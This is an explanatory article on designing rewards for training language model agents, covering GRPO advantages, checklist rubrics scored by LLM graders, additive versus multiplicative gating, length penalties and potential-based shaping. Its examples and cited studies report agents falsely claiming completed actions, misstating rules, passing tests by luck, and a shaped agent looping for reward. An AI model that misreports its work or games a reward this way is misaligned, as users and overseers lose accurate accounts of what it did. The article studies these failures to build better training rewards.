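# Rubric and checklist rewards for training language model agents: LLM graders, success signals and multiplicative gating

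## Rewards, rubrics and graders in the training of agents

A language model agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, calling tools such as search engines, databases or a code interpreter and reading what they return. Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. For some tasks, a short program can compute the reward by running a test suite or inspecting a database. The result is dependable but coarse, either 1 or 0. Many tasks have no such program, and where one exists, it often checks only the end state. Developers therefore also use rubrics, which are sets of weighted criteria for judging an attempt, and have a second language model, the LLM grader, decide which criteria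 the attempt meets. When an attempt has both a program's result and a rubric score, developers either add the two or multiply them. Multiplying them is known as multiplicative gating, and it makes the reward zero if either score is zero.

Rubrics come from educational measurement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), reports that language model researchers first used rubrics to evaluate finished models and only later, mostly from 2025, as training rewards. Reward models came before rubrics in training. They learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and give each new answer a single score with no explanation. Constitutional AI, from 2022, used a fixed, written list of principles for every prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) contrasts this with current rubrics,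 which usually apply to one task.

### One task, from prompt to reward

Suppose a user writes, "Book a return flight from Lisbon to Vienna and three nights in a hotel, 12 to 15 May, for at most €700 in all, and ask me before you pay." The language model being trained, called the policy, receives this request and a list of its tools. It generates some reasoning and then a tool call, such as a flight search with cities and dates as arguments. The training environment returns a list of flights or an error message, and the policy generates its next step from that. This repeats until the policy sends a final message. One such attempt is called a rollout, and its full record (reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and final message) is called the trajectory.

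*Planner-R1* (2025) trained a travel-planning agent with seven tools, including a calculator and searches for flights, accommodation and restaurants, all connected to a sandbox with millions of records. At each step, the agent received the whole history so far. The basic reward came only at the end and indicated success or failure.

In the Vienna example, a program can check that the booking database contains the right flights and hotel nights and that they cost no more than €700. The program's output, 1 or 0, is a success signal. Such a signal can be very demanding. In TravelPlanner, a benchmark for planning agents, a plan succeeds only if it meets all 13 constraints, and *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) attributes 45% of failures to the budget. Other travel requests, such as "plan us a relaxed week somewhere warm", have no right answer that a program could check against, so *DeepTravel* (2025) treats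 open-ended travel planning as a task without ground truth.

Now let the policy attempt the Vienna task four times:

- Rollout A compares several options, adds up €640 with taxes, shows the user the choice, gets a yes and books.
- Rollout B books the first flight and the first hotel in the search results, without asking and without adding anything up. The total happens to be €690.
- Rollout C works much like A but forgets the city tax, and the trip costs €715.
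- Rollout D searches the wrong month, gets an error from the booking tool, and tells the user that the trip is booked.

The success signal is 1 for A and B and 0 for C and D.

### From rewards to an update

Most of the experiments on rubric rewards use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close relative of it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method for mathematics problems. For each task it runs as follows:

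1. Sample a group of $G$ rollouts from the current policy.
2. Score each one, which gives rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward $\bar r$ from each reward.
4. Divide by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$, the spread of the rewards.
5. Update the policy.

Steps 3 and 4 give the advantage of rollout $i$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{G}\textstyle\sum_j (r_j - \bar r)^2}$$

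The update raises the probability of every token the policy wrote in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers it when the advantage is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage. To keep the steps small, the algorithm clips how far one update can move a probability and penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model. In the basic version, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a pointless search in a good trajectory is reinforced as much as the decisive one.

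The four Vienna rollouts have a mean reward of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5, so A and B each get $(1 - 0.5)/0.5 = +1$, and C and D each get $-1$. If B had also failed, the rewards would be 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a spread of about 0.43. A would then get +1.73 and the other three would each get −0.58.

If all four rollouts had succeeded, or all four had failed, every reward would equal the mean and every advantage would be zero. The policy would not change, however much computation the rollouts used. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such cases zero-variance prompts.

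Unanimous groups are common. If the policy succeeds at a task with probability $p$, a group of $G$ rollouts is unanimous with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a task it solves one time in twenty, a group of four is unanimous 81% of the time. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight, on a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports a similar figure for agents trained in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, where about 40% of the batch had an advantage of zero. Those rollouts also shrink the update, because the loss is averaged over the whole batch. If half the batch has zero advantage, the update is half as large.

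Larger groups help but require more computation. Bay and Yearick calculate that a task with a 5% success rate needs 69 rollouts before the expected update comes within 5% of its large-group value, compared with 11 for a task with a 50% success rate. *DeepSeekMath* could use 64 samples per question because each was a short written solution. An agent's rollout may contain dozens of tool calls, and *HiMAP-Travel* used groups of four.

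Dividing by the spread is the contested step. With 0/1 rewards a successful rollout's advantage equals the square root of failures over successes, so a lone success among eight gets about 2.65, where a success in an evenly split group gets 1. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) identifies the risk in this: if the lone success came about by chance, training reinforces it with that large weight all the same. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes the division as making nearly decided tasks outweigh contested ones. For single rollouts that is right. For the update as a whole it is too strong, because Bay and Yearick prove that with 0/1 rewards the group's total update scales with $\sigma$ itself, which is 0.5 for an even split of eight and 0.33 for a split of one to seven. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves the division out, and the same two figures become 0.25 and 0.11.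 So the division does shift weight towards lopsided groups, but evenly split ones still count most. (DAPO, another variant, discards the unanimous groups and samples more tasks to fill the batch.)

Advantages depend only on differences between rewards within a group, which is the important property for rubrics. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, and so does multiplying every reward by the same positive number, provided the division is in place.

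### What a success signal leaves out

Rollouts C and D both received −1, though C missed the budget by €15 and D booked nothing and claimed it had. The success signal does not measure partial progress. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) makes the same point about software agents, for which the usual reward is 1 if the code passes all tests. This reward treats all failures alike and all successes alike, whatever their length or quality. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), on tool-using agents, argues that a finer score is most informative for failures, since it can rank them by how close they came to success. A finer score can also distinguish between rollouts in a group where all of them failed. *Bench2Robust* (2026) gave a tool-using agent's failed attempts some credit for the share of required actions they had completed, and reports that 38% of its training tasks would otherwise have had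 no variance in reward.

Rollout B shows the opposite gap, since it got the same +1 as A for a trip that came in under the limit by luck. Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among coding agents in *AgentLens*. They took 1,136 trajectories that had passed the tests on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and compared each with a map built from other passing trajectories on the same task. They classed 10.7% as "Lucky Passes", with blind retries, edits that broke things already fixed, or no check of the result. The share ranged from 0.5% to 23.2% across eight models. These percentages depend on the cut-off chosen on a 100-point score, and a sound but unusual route can score low because it differs from the map. Still, the spread between models is wide enough to show that passing the tests is better evidence of sound work for some models than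 for others.

B also paid without asking. Such conduct can leave the end state unchanged, and then no check of the end state will catch it. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined three models on τ-bench, where agents handle airline and retail customers played by another language model. Between 27% and 78% of the successes that the benchmark counted contained a violation, such as breaking the company's rules, misstating them to the customer, or claiming an action the agent had not taken. That range calls for some caution, because one violation on any of six dimensions disqualified a success, and the judge, GPT-5, was also one of the three models tested. Cao and colleagues also read 131 cases by hand and found faults in the benchmark as well as in the agents' behavior. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) similarly found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58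 trajectories by Claude 3.5 Sonnet that had a perfect reward on τ², the successor benchmark. Both studies evaluated agents rather than training them, but a training run with the same success signal would have given each of those trajectories full marks.

*EnvFactory* (2026) explains that tool-using agents can usually complete a task in more than one valid way, which makes it a problem to compare their steps with a single reference trajectory. For example, two searches that only read data can come in either order, and a harmless setting, such as how many results to return, can vary. A criterion can specify only what matters, such as that the agent asked before it paid, and leave the rest open.

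### A checklist and its score

A criterion is one statement about an attempt that a grader judges to hold or not. A checklist is a rubric in which every criterion is a yes-or-no question. Here is one for the Vienna task, with the verdicts a careful grader would give:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flights match the requested cities and dates | 3 | yes | yes | yes | no |
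| The hotel booking covers all three nights | 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The agent added up the full price, taxes included, before booking | 2 | yes | no | no | no |
| The final message gives prices and booking references as the tools returned them | 1 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The agent paid for nothing before the user agreed (prohibition) | 2 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| **Score** | | **1.0** | **0.6** | **0.8** | **0.2** |

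The third and fifth items concern how the agent worked. A rubric made up of such items alone is a process rubric.

The score is a normalized weighted sum, in the form that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) use in *Rubrics as Rewards*, an influential study of medical and scientific questions with single written answers, not of agents:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the attempt meets it and 0 if not. For rollout B this gives $(3 + 2 + 1)/10 = 0.6$. Dividing by the total weight makes scores comparable between tasks whose checklists differ in length. A success signal is the special case with a single criterion, checked by a program instead of a grader.

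If the checklist score is the whole reward, GRPO turns scores of 1.0, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2 into advantages of +1.18, −0.17, +0.51 and −1.52. This order differs from that of the success signal. Training reinforces C, which broke the budget, and mildly discourages B, which kept to it. One can defend this because C's habits are better than B's, or object because the user asked for a trip under €700 and C did not deliver one. The choice between adding and multiplying the two signals matters because they can conflict in this way.

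The prohibition is phrased positively, so that compliance earns points. If the item instead read "the agent paid before the user agreed" with a weight of −2, the total weight would fall to 6 and a flawless rollout would score $8/6$, above 1. Gunjal and colleagues use the positive form in training, with a weight of 0.9 for such "pitfall" items, against 1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important and 0.3 for optional ones. The drawback of the positive form is that an agent that does nothing breaks no prohibition and so earns the points, as D's score of 0.2 shows.

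When scores can fall between 0 and 1, dividing by the spread also means that a small grading error can determine the whole update if the rollouts in a group are nearly equal. For example, four rollouts might all deserve 0.9 because they miss only the lowest-weighted item. If the grader wrongly credits one of them with that item, that rollout scores 1.0 and gets an advantage of +1.73, while the other three get −0.58 each. One true success among three failures would produce the same advantages. Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the wrongly credited rollout would get an advantage of 0.075, compared with 0.75 for the true success.

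The older alternative to a checklist is to ask a grader for one overall mark out of ten. Chen and colleagues call the overall mark holistic and the yes-or-no list atomic, with an intermediate "analytic" form that gives each of several qualities its own graded score. An overall 7 doesn't show what was wrong, and the grader weighs price, dates and consent afresh each time. With a checklist, the developer sets those weights in advance and can inspect each verdict. But anything the list omits has no effect on the score. A hotel 40 kilometres outside Vienna would pass all five items above, while a grader giving an overall mark might well mark it down. Gunjal and colleagues also tried a hybrid in which the grader sees the full list but gives a single mark, which leaves the weighting to the grader.

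### Who writes the criteria, and what the grader reads

Experts write some rubrics by hand. The largest example that Chen and colleagues describe is HealthBench, an evaluation of medical conversations for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, nearly ten for each of 5,000 conversations. Few developers can pay for that across a training set, so a language model usually writes the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues gave the model a reference answer for each question, as a stand-in for an expert, and asked for 7 to 20 items. The resulting rubrics average 7.5 items. Developers can also combine the two methods by having a model draft the criteria and experts revise them once.

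Rubric criteria for agents can be drawn from trajectories. One method in Chen and colleagues' survey extracts the steps that several successful trajectories share, which filters out steps found only in a lucky one. *DRACO* (2026) trains tool-using agents without a success signal, using a language model to generate criteria from the policy's own rollouts and merge them across the group. Criteria drawn from trajectories can be very specific to the task, but a mistake that appears in every rollout is hard to notice by comparing them.

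Most of these rubrics are created before training and stay fixed. A fixed rubric measures the same thing throughout, but an improving policy may eventually satisfy every item, and GRPO gets no training signal when all rollouts in a group score the same. Some methods therefore revise the criteria during training. OnlineRubrics, for example, compares the current policy's outputs with a reference model's at each step and turns the differences into new criteria. But scores from early and late in training are then no longer comparable, and Shan and Shao warn of feedback loops when the policy and rubric change together.

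The last design choice is what the grader reads. For a single written answer, it reads the question, the answer and the criteria. An agent's trajectory can be very long, and researchers differ in what they show the grader. The judge in Cao and colleagues' study received the company's rules, the task's ground truth and the entire transcript, and had to name the turn at which each failure occurred. In *Choosing Before Acting* (2026), GPT-4o read the request, a reference trajectory, the agent's tool calls, shortened tool outputs and the final message. It could answer "yes", "partial" or "no", and the paper's headline success rate counts "partial" as success, so that rate is a grader's opinion and not a success signal in the sense above. Both set-ups were used for evaluation, but a grader used in training is also limited by what it reads. It needs the full tool outputs to judge whether the Vienna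 agent reported prices correctly, and the order of events to judge whether the agent asked before paying. A grader that reads only the final message could not check rollout D's claim that the trip is booked.

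## Adding or multiplying: what the two formulas imply

GRPO needs a single reward, so a developer who has both a success signal $s$ and a checklist score $c$ for each attempt must combine them. Three formulas cover most of the ways to do so:

- the sum, $w s + (1-w)\,c$
- the product, $s\,c$
- the bounded product, $s\,(1-k+k\,c)$

The weight $w$ sets how much of the sum depends on success. In the bounded product, $k$ sets how much of a successful attempt's reward depends on the checklist. At $k=0$, only success counts, and at $k=1$, the formula is the plain product. At $k=0.2$, every success earns at least 0.8. Success is a hard gate in both products, since a failed attempt earns zero whatever its checklist score.

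Here are the rewards for the four Vienna rollouts, with GRPO's advantages in brackets:

| Rollout | $s$ | $c$ | Sum, $w=0.5$ | Product | Bounded product, $k=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: careful, within budget | 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 (+1.22) | 1.00 (+1.41) | 1.00 (+1.08) |
| B: careless, within budget | 1 | 0.6 | 0.80 (+0.64) | 0.60 (+0.47) | 0.92 (+0.92) |
| C: careful, €15 over | 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 (−0.50) | 0 (−0.94) | 0 (−1.00) |
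| D: booked nothing | 0 | 0.2 | 0.10 (−1.36) | 0 (−0.94) | 0 (−1.00) |

All three formulas rank A first and B second, whereas the checklist score alone ranked C above B. Of the two failures, C and D, the sum discourages D much more, while the two products discourage both equally.

### How the formulas rank attempts

The sum guarantees that every success outranks every failure only if $w$ is above one half, because a success that meets no criteria earns $w$ and a failure that meets all of them earns $1-w$. With a smaller weight, the order depends on the actual rubric scores. In the Vienna group, C overtakes B only when $w$ is below one sixth.

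Some working designs are exactly at that boundary. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) trained models on abductive reasoning (finding the best explanation for some evidence), using single-answer tasks without agents. Two of its variants weighted correctness and one process score at 0.5 each, so a wrong answer with a perfect process score tied with a right answer that had a process score of zero. Both variants still beat training on correctness alone. A three-part sum did better again, with an average accuracy of 52.1 for Qwen3-4B, against 50.3 and 50.2 for the two-part sums. These results support giving process some credit, but they don't show whether multiplying would have done better.

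Developers can also give success more weight by scaling up its reward. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) trained a tool-calling agent with a reward of +4 for the exact classification, minus 2 for each rank the agent was off. It added a process reward for the quality of the agent's tool calls.

However, a component's nominal weight can be very different from its effect in training. *Decomposer* (2026), a study of converting music into programs, points out that the component that varies most can dominate the advantage whatever its weight. The extreme case is a group in which every rollout failed. The term $w s$ is then the same for every rollout, so subtracting the group mean removes it, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the common factor $1-w$. A developer who sets $w=0.99$ therefore gets the same advantages in that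 group as one who sets $w=0$. If four failures have checklist scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, which is as strong an update as a mixed group would produce.

In an all-failed group, the sum trains the policy on the checklist alone, and the product gives no signal. Which is preferable depends on whether a better checklist score means the agent came closer to success, as it does for C. But an agent that adds up prices, asks the user for approval, and never books anything would earn the points for adding up and for not paying early. Its score of 0.4 would always be higher than D's.

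When every rollout in a group succeeds, all three formulas give the same advantages under GRPO. The sum becomes $w+(1-w)c$, the product becomes $c$ and the bounded product becomes $1-k+kc$. These differ only in offset and scale, which GRPO removes by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so differences in checklist score are multiplied by $1-w$, 1 or $k$, respectively.

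A mixed group can also go wrong when its successes score lower on the checklist than its failures. Take two successes with a checklist score of 0.1 and two failures with a score of 1.0. At $w=0.5$ the successes earn 0.55 and the failures 0.50, and dividing by the small spread gives advantages of +1 and −1. At $w=0.45$ the successes earn 0.505 and the failures 0.55, so the update reverses. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes the general problem that when components vary in opposite directions, the spread of their sum can shrink towards zero, and noise then produces very large advantages.

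*GDPO* (2026) proposes normalizing each component separately within the group, adding the results and rescaling them across the batch. This also preserves distinctions that a sum loses. Suppose a group has two rollouts and two pass-or-fail rewards, and one rollout fails both. Under GRPO, the other rollout gets an advantage of +1 whether it passes one or both. With separate normalization, it gets +1 for passing one and +2 for passing both, before the final rescaling. The paper reports better convergence on both format and correctness in a tool-calling task. If developers apply the weights after the separate normalization, $w=0.99$ does shrink the checklist's influence in an all-failed group, as they presumably intended. Grading noise remains a problem because GDPO still divides the checklist component by its own spread. The small constant in the denominator handles a component that is identical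 for every rollout, but a single mistaken verdict usually creates a spread far larger than that constant.

### Trading success for checklist points

A reward that ranks single attempts correctly can still lead training to favour a less successful policy. A policy produces a mixture of successes and failures, and a change in its behaviour can raise its checklist score while lowering its success rate. This could easily happen to an agent with a step limit, because every extra confirmation or price check earns points but uses up a step the agent may need to finish the task.

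Suppose a policy succeeds on 20% of its attempts with an average checklist score of 0.5, and training could change these figures to 12% and 0.9. For simplicity, suppose also that the average checklist score is the same among successes and failures.

| | Before: 20%, $c=0.5$ | After: 12%, $c=0.9$ | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success signal alone | 0.200 | 0.120 | −40% |
| Sum, $w=0.5$ | 0.35 | 0.51 | +46% |
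| Product | 0.100 | 0.108 | +8% |
| Bounded product, $k=0.2$ | 0.180 | 0.118 | −35% |

The change raises the summed reward substantially. Even with $w$ increased to 0.8, the average reward rises from 0.260 to 0.276. The change lowers the average reward only if $w$ exceeds five sixths, which is well above the one half that guarantees the right order between single attempts.

The change also raises the average reward under the product, but only by 8%. A failed attempt gets no reward, but the average is the success rate multiplied by the average checklist score of the successful attempts, so a gain in one factor can offset a loss in the other. Here the success rate falls to 0.6 times its old value and the checklist score rises to 1.8 times its old value, and $0.6 \times 1.8 = 1.08$. A plain product can therefore still give a higher average reward to an agent that succeeds less often but scores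 better on the checklist when it does. This limitation is easy to miss because the gate works perfectly on each attempt.

The bounded product limits how far the policy can trade success for checklist score. Each success earns a reward between $1-k$ and 1, so if the success rate falls by more than a fraction $k$ of its old value, the average reward must fall, however much the checklist score improves. With $k=0.2$, the policy in this example could never increase its average reward if its success rate dropped below 16%.

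These averages show which way the reward pushes training, but they don't predict a run exactly, because GRPO rescales each group's rewards by their spread. This rescaling mostly favours the bounded product. Success determines most of the advantage in a mixed group when $k$ is small, and the checklist has its full effect once every attempt in a group succeeds.

*StructReward* (2026) uses a version of the bounded product for multimodal reasoning, again with single answers:

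$$R = 0.10\,R_{\text{fmt}} + 0.25\,R_{\text{right}} + 0.75\,R_{\text{right}}\,R_{\text{rule}}\,(1 + 0.15\,R_{\text{cons}})$$

$R_{\text{right}}$ is 1 for a correct final answer, $R_{\text{rule}}$ measures how far the reasoning steps match a reference, $R_{\text{cons}}$ checks that the last step agrees with the stated answer, and $R_{\text{fmt}}$ rewards the required format. Apart from the format and consistency terms, this is $s(0.25+0.75c)$, the bounded product with $k=0.75$. The paper uses the gate so that matching steps count as evidence only once the answer is right. A wrong answer can still earn the 0.10 for format, because that term lies outside the gate. With $k$ this high, the average reward in the 20%-to-12% example falls from 0.125 to 0.111, but the formula guarantees a lower average reward only once the success rate has dropped by more than three quarters.

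### What gating costs

The most obvious drawback of a gated reward is that, like the success signal alone, it produces no update from a group in which every attempt fails. Some methods are deliberately designed this way. For example, Gated Reward Accumulation withholds step rewards from software agents until the outcome reward passes a threshold.

A gate can discard a lot of information about a failed attempt. In *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of professional computer work, the most common scoring pattern is a yes-or-no precondition followed by a quality score. In a machining task, a toolpath that would cause a collision scores zero, however closely the simulated part resembles the reference. A toolpath that passes gets a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.70 on the share of the surface within 0.3 mm of the reference and 0.30 on the share within 2 mm. The gate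 is meant to keep superficially close work from earning credit.

In a music transcription task from the same benchmark, an agent found the matching project and exported a MIDI file, but the run did not confirm the required PDF score and screenshot. The run scored 0.0, and pitch and rhythm were never graded. This rule is defensible for evaluation because the client asked for all three files, but as a training reward it would give the attempt the same score as one in which the agent never opened the software.

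A second problem arises when most attempts succeed. A group in which every attempt succeeds produces no update from the success signal alone. Once a checklist is added, that group's update depends entirely on the grader, and a single grading error among nearly equal rollouts can determine all of it. At a 90% success rate, 43% of groups of eight are all successes.

Choosing a small $k$ does not help here. If every attempt in a group succeeds and deserves 0.9, but the grader gives one of them 0.8, the rewards at $k=0.2$ are 0.96 for that attempt and 0.98 for the others. GRPO divides this smaller difference by a proportionally smaller standard deviation, so the advantages are the same as with the plain product. To avoid this, a developer can leave out the division or skip groups whose rewards are nearly equal. The sum has the same weakness, so the problem comes from combining a checklist with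 the success signal at all, and gating does not prevent it.

Gates become much riskier when a grader decides whether they open. Suppose an attempt must meet ten required criteria to earn anything, and the grader wrongly fails each criterion 3% of the time. If the errors are independent, a perfect attempt passes with probability

$$0.97^{10} \approx 0.74$$

More than a quarter of perfect attempts would earn zero. If the developer averaged the same ten verdicts instead, a perfect attempt would score 0.97 on average, and one mistake would remove a tenth of the reward instead of all of it. The grader's error rate per criterion would have to fall to about 0.5% for 95% of perfect attempts to pass the gate.

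GRPO makes these errors more harmful. In a group of four perfect attempts, there is a 70% chance that the gate lets some through and blocks at least one of the others. Training would then discourage perfect work. The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because a grader that misreads a trajectory may wrongly mark several criteria as unmet for the same reason, and errors that cluster in this way block fewer perfect attempts. The gate also rarely lets a bad attempt through. If the grader also wrongly passes an unmet criterion 3% of the time, an attempt that misses one of the ten criteria gets through only about 2% of the time. How long a list of required criteria can be depends on the measured error rates of actual graders, which a later section covers.

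Sun and colleagues reduce this risk by using code for their gates wherever possible, but a few gates depend on a vision model. In one task, the agent has to rebuild a computer game in a particular program, and the model checks whether an orange, sun-like circle appears in the top-left corner of the window. A narrow question like that is easier to get right than "is this well made?", but a wrong answer still sets the task's score to zero.

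Multiplying two graded scores has a milder form of the same problem. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) scores each action taken by an agent that operates graphical interfaces, along with the group of actions it belongs to, and multiplies the two scores. An action earns a high reward only if the agent executed it correctly and the group helped with the task. If both scores should be 1 and the critic gives 0.8 for each, the product is 0.64, while the average would be 0.8. The method adds the outcome reward as a separate term in the advantage rather than including it in the product.

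### Length control as a test of multiplication

Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning tend to write longer and longer answers, and developers have tried many ways of combining a reward for correctness with a penalty for length. The two rewards resemble a success signal and an easy checklist, because a model can write a short answer without solving anything. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compared additive and multiplicative versions on mathematics, code and chat. Their method, GR³, multiplies the task reward $R$ by a factor that shrinks as the answer gets longer:

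$$R' = R \cdot f, \qquad f = \frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of the answer and $\bar\ell$ is the average length in its group. With $\alpha=0.33$, the value used for mathematics and code, a correct answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice that length keeps 60%.

Their analysis starts from the reward minus its group average, which is the top half of GRPO's advantage. For the additive reward $R+\lambda f$, this is

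$$(R-\mu_R) + \lambda\,(f-\mu_f)$$

where $\mu$ stands for a group average. The length term has the fixed weight $\lambda$ whether the answer is right or wrong. For the product it is

$$R\,(f-\mu_f) + \mu_f\,(R-\mu_R) - \mathrm{Cov}(R,f)$$

The length difference is now multiplied by $R$, so it has no effect when an answer earns 0 and counts in full when the answer earns 1.

For a reward of 0 or 1, Li and colleagues then prove that multiplying is the same as applying a hard gate to the length penalty. The proof takes two lines. Write the factor as one plus a penalty, $f = 1 + \lambda P$ with $P$ negative, and compare $R f$ with a gated sum that adds $\lambda P$ only to correct answers:

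- If $R=0$, both rewards are 0.
- If $R=1$, both rewards are $1+\lambda P$.

The bounded product can be rewritten in the same way, as $s - k\,s\,(1-c)$. It gives 1 for success and deducts up to $k$ for unmet criteria, but only from successful attempts.

The equivalence ends when the reward can take values between 0 and 1, as it does when a reward model scores a chat response. A hard gate then needs a threshold, and the length penalty applies in full to responses just above it but not to those just below. Multiplication avoids this jump because the penalty grows smoothly with the quality of the response. Li and colleagues tried several thresholds in chat training, and all of them led to lower task reward than standard GRPO and to responses shorter than the model usually wrote before training. Multiplication matched standard GRPO's task reward and still limited length. This is reasonable evidence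 for soft gates on graded rewards, but it concerns only one kind of penalty, and a program can measure length without error, whereas checklist scores can be wrong.

With the purely additive penalty, the model quickly shortened its answers and its task reward fell at every $\lambda$ tested. The cancellation in unanimous groups would explain why none of these values worked, since a group of wrong answers trains the model on length alone, at full strength, however small $\lambda$ is.

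The main results for GR³ compare well with standard GRPO. On these benchmarks a higher score is better:

| Model and benchmark | GRPO: score | GRPO: tokens | GR³: score | GR³: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 57.1 | 11,079 | 60.1 | 7,923 |
| 7B model, MATH500 (mathematics) | 92.1 | 5,006 | 94.0 | 1,764 |
| 7B model, LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 42.4 | 10,956 | 41.6 | 7,504 |
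| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard-Auto (chat) | 90.6 | 2,343 | 92.8 | 1,178 |

Code scores fell slightly at this model size, so "without trade-offs" in the paper's title is a little strong. The reductions in length are large everywhere.

It is less clear how much of this is due to multiplication. A competing method by Arora and Zanette applies its length penalty only to correct answers, which the proof shows is a form of multiplication. Its MATH500 score still fell to 76.0 with a weak penalty and 60.5 with a strong one, against 87.2 for standard GRPO in the same comparison. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the penalty's scale. The method divides the difference in length by the spread of lengths in the group, so on easy questions, where all the answers are about equally long, a few extra tokens bring a severe penalty. GR³ divides by the average length instead, which never gets close to zero. Since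 both methods gate the penalty, the difference between them must come from the penalty's shape. Gating keeps short wrong answers from earning extra reward, but a badly scaled penalty can still harm correct answers.

In the chat experiments, this scaling halved the average response length compared with GRPO, even though $\alpha$ was only 0.00133 and a response of average length lost only about 0.1% of its reward. This is probably because strong responses to the same prompt earn nearly equal rewards, and dividing by a small spread enlarges tiny differences.

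Li and colleagues argue that when nearly every answer in a group is correct, some correct answers must get a negative advantage, no matter how weak the penalty. This is strictly true only when every answer is correct. One failure among sixteen lowers the group's mean by a sixteenth, so every correct answer keeps a positive advantage as long as no correct answer's factor is more than about 6% below the average for correct answers. In practice, they choose $\alpha$ so that a typical correct answer keeps a non-negative advantage, and they drop groups in which every answer gets the maximum reward.

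The same reasoning applies to the bounded product. Each success gets a reward of at least $1-k$, and the group's mean reward cannot exceed the share of successes. Every success therefore has a positive advantage if $k$ is smaller than the share of failures. At $k=0.2$, one failure in a group of four is enough to guarantee this, but with only one failure in a group of eight, training could discourage a success that has a low checklist score.

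### Dense reward that leaves the best policy unchanged

Gating protects the goal by giving failed attempts no reward. Potential-based shaping, an older technique, also protects the goal but rewards progress along the way. Its best-known form comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), although the course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the underlying transformation to Porteus in 1975.

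The problem it solves is clear in an example from Klassen (2016), whose slides present the paper. A cyclist loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so each trip forward and back earns 1 point, and the best policy is to repeat it forever. Klassen quotes a real case from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), whose simulated cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

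The remedy is to charge for going back as much as the agent earned for going forward. Let $x$ be the current state, which for a language model agent is everything that has happened so far, and let the potential $\Phi(x)$ be a number that estimates how good that state is. When the agent moves from $x$ to $x'$, it receives its normal reward plus

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards and is 1 if there is no discounting. In the bicycle example, the potential rises by 3 with each step forward and falls by 3 with each step back. Going forward and back now costs 2 points, exactly as it did before the designer interfered.

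Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the intermediate potentials cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F_t = \gamma^T\,\Phi(x_T) - \Phi(x_0)$$

If the potential of the final state is zero, only $-\Phi(x_0)$ remains. This term depends only on where the agent started, so shaping cannot change which policy is best. Klassen notes that the value of every policy shifts by the same amount, so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

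The guarantee holds under these conditions:

- The bonus is a difference of potentials, with no extra reward for particular actions.
- The shaping term and the ordinary return use the same discount factor, as *Length Value Model* (2026) specifies.
- In episodes of finite length, every final state has a potential of zero, a condition that *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) takes from Grześ (2017).
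- Without discounting, every policy must eventually reach an end state from which it can earn nothing more.

Ng and colleagues also prove that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. So a bonus given once for each completed checklist item, and never taken back, is not generally guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly notes that, in reward functions written by language models, a one-time milestone bonus can still change which trajectory gets more reward, and a bonus at every step can favour longer trajectories.

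Sources disagree on whether the potential may change during training. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping* states that the guarantee survives, citing Devlin and Kudenko (2012). *Length Value Model* recommends a fixed potential because the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential changes with the policy. The formula is consistent with both positions. Its terms cancel as long as the agent gives back, on leaving a state, exactly the potential it received on arriving, so revising the potential in between breaks the cancellation. Devlin and Kudenko's result covers changing potentials that meet this condition, not arbitrary bonuses that vary over time.

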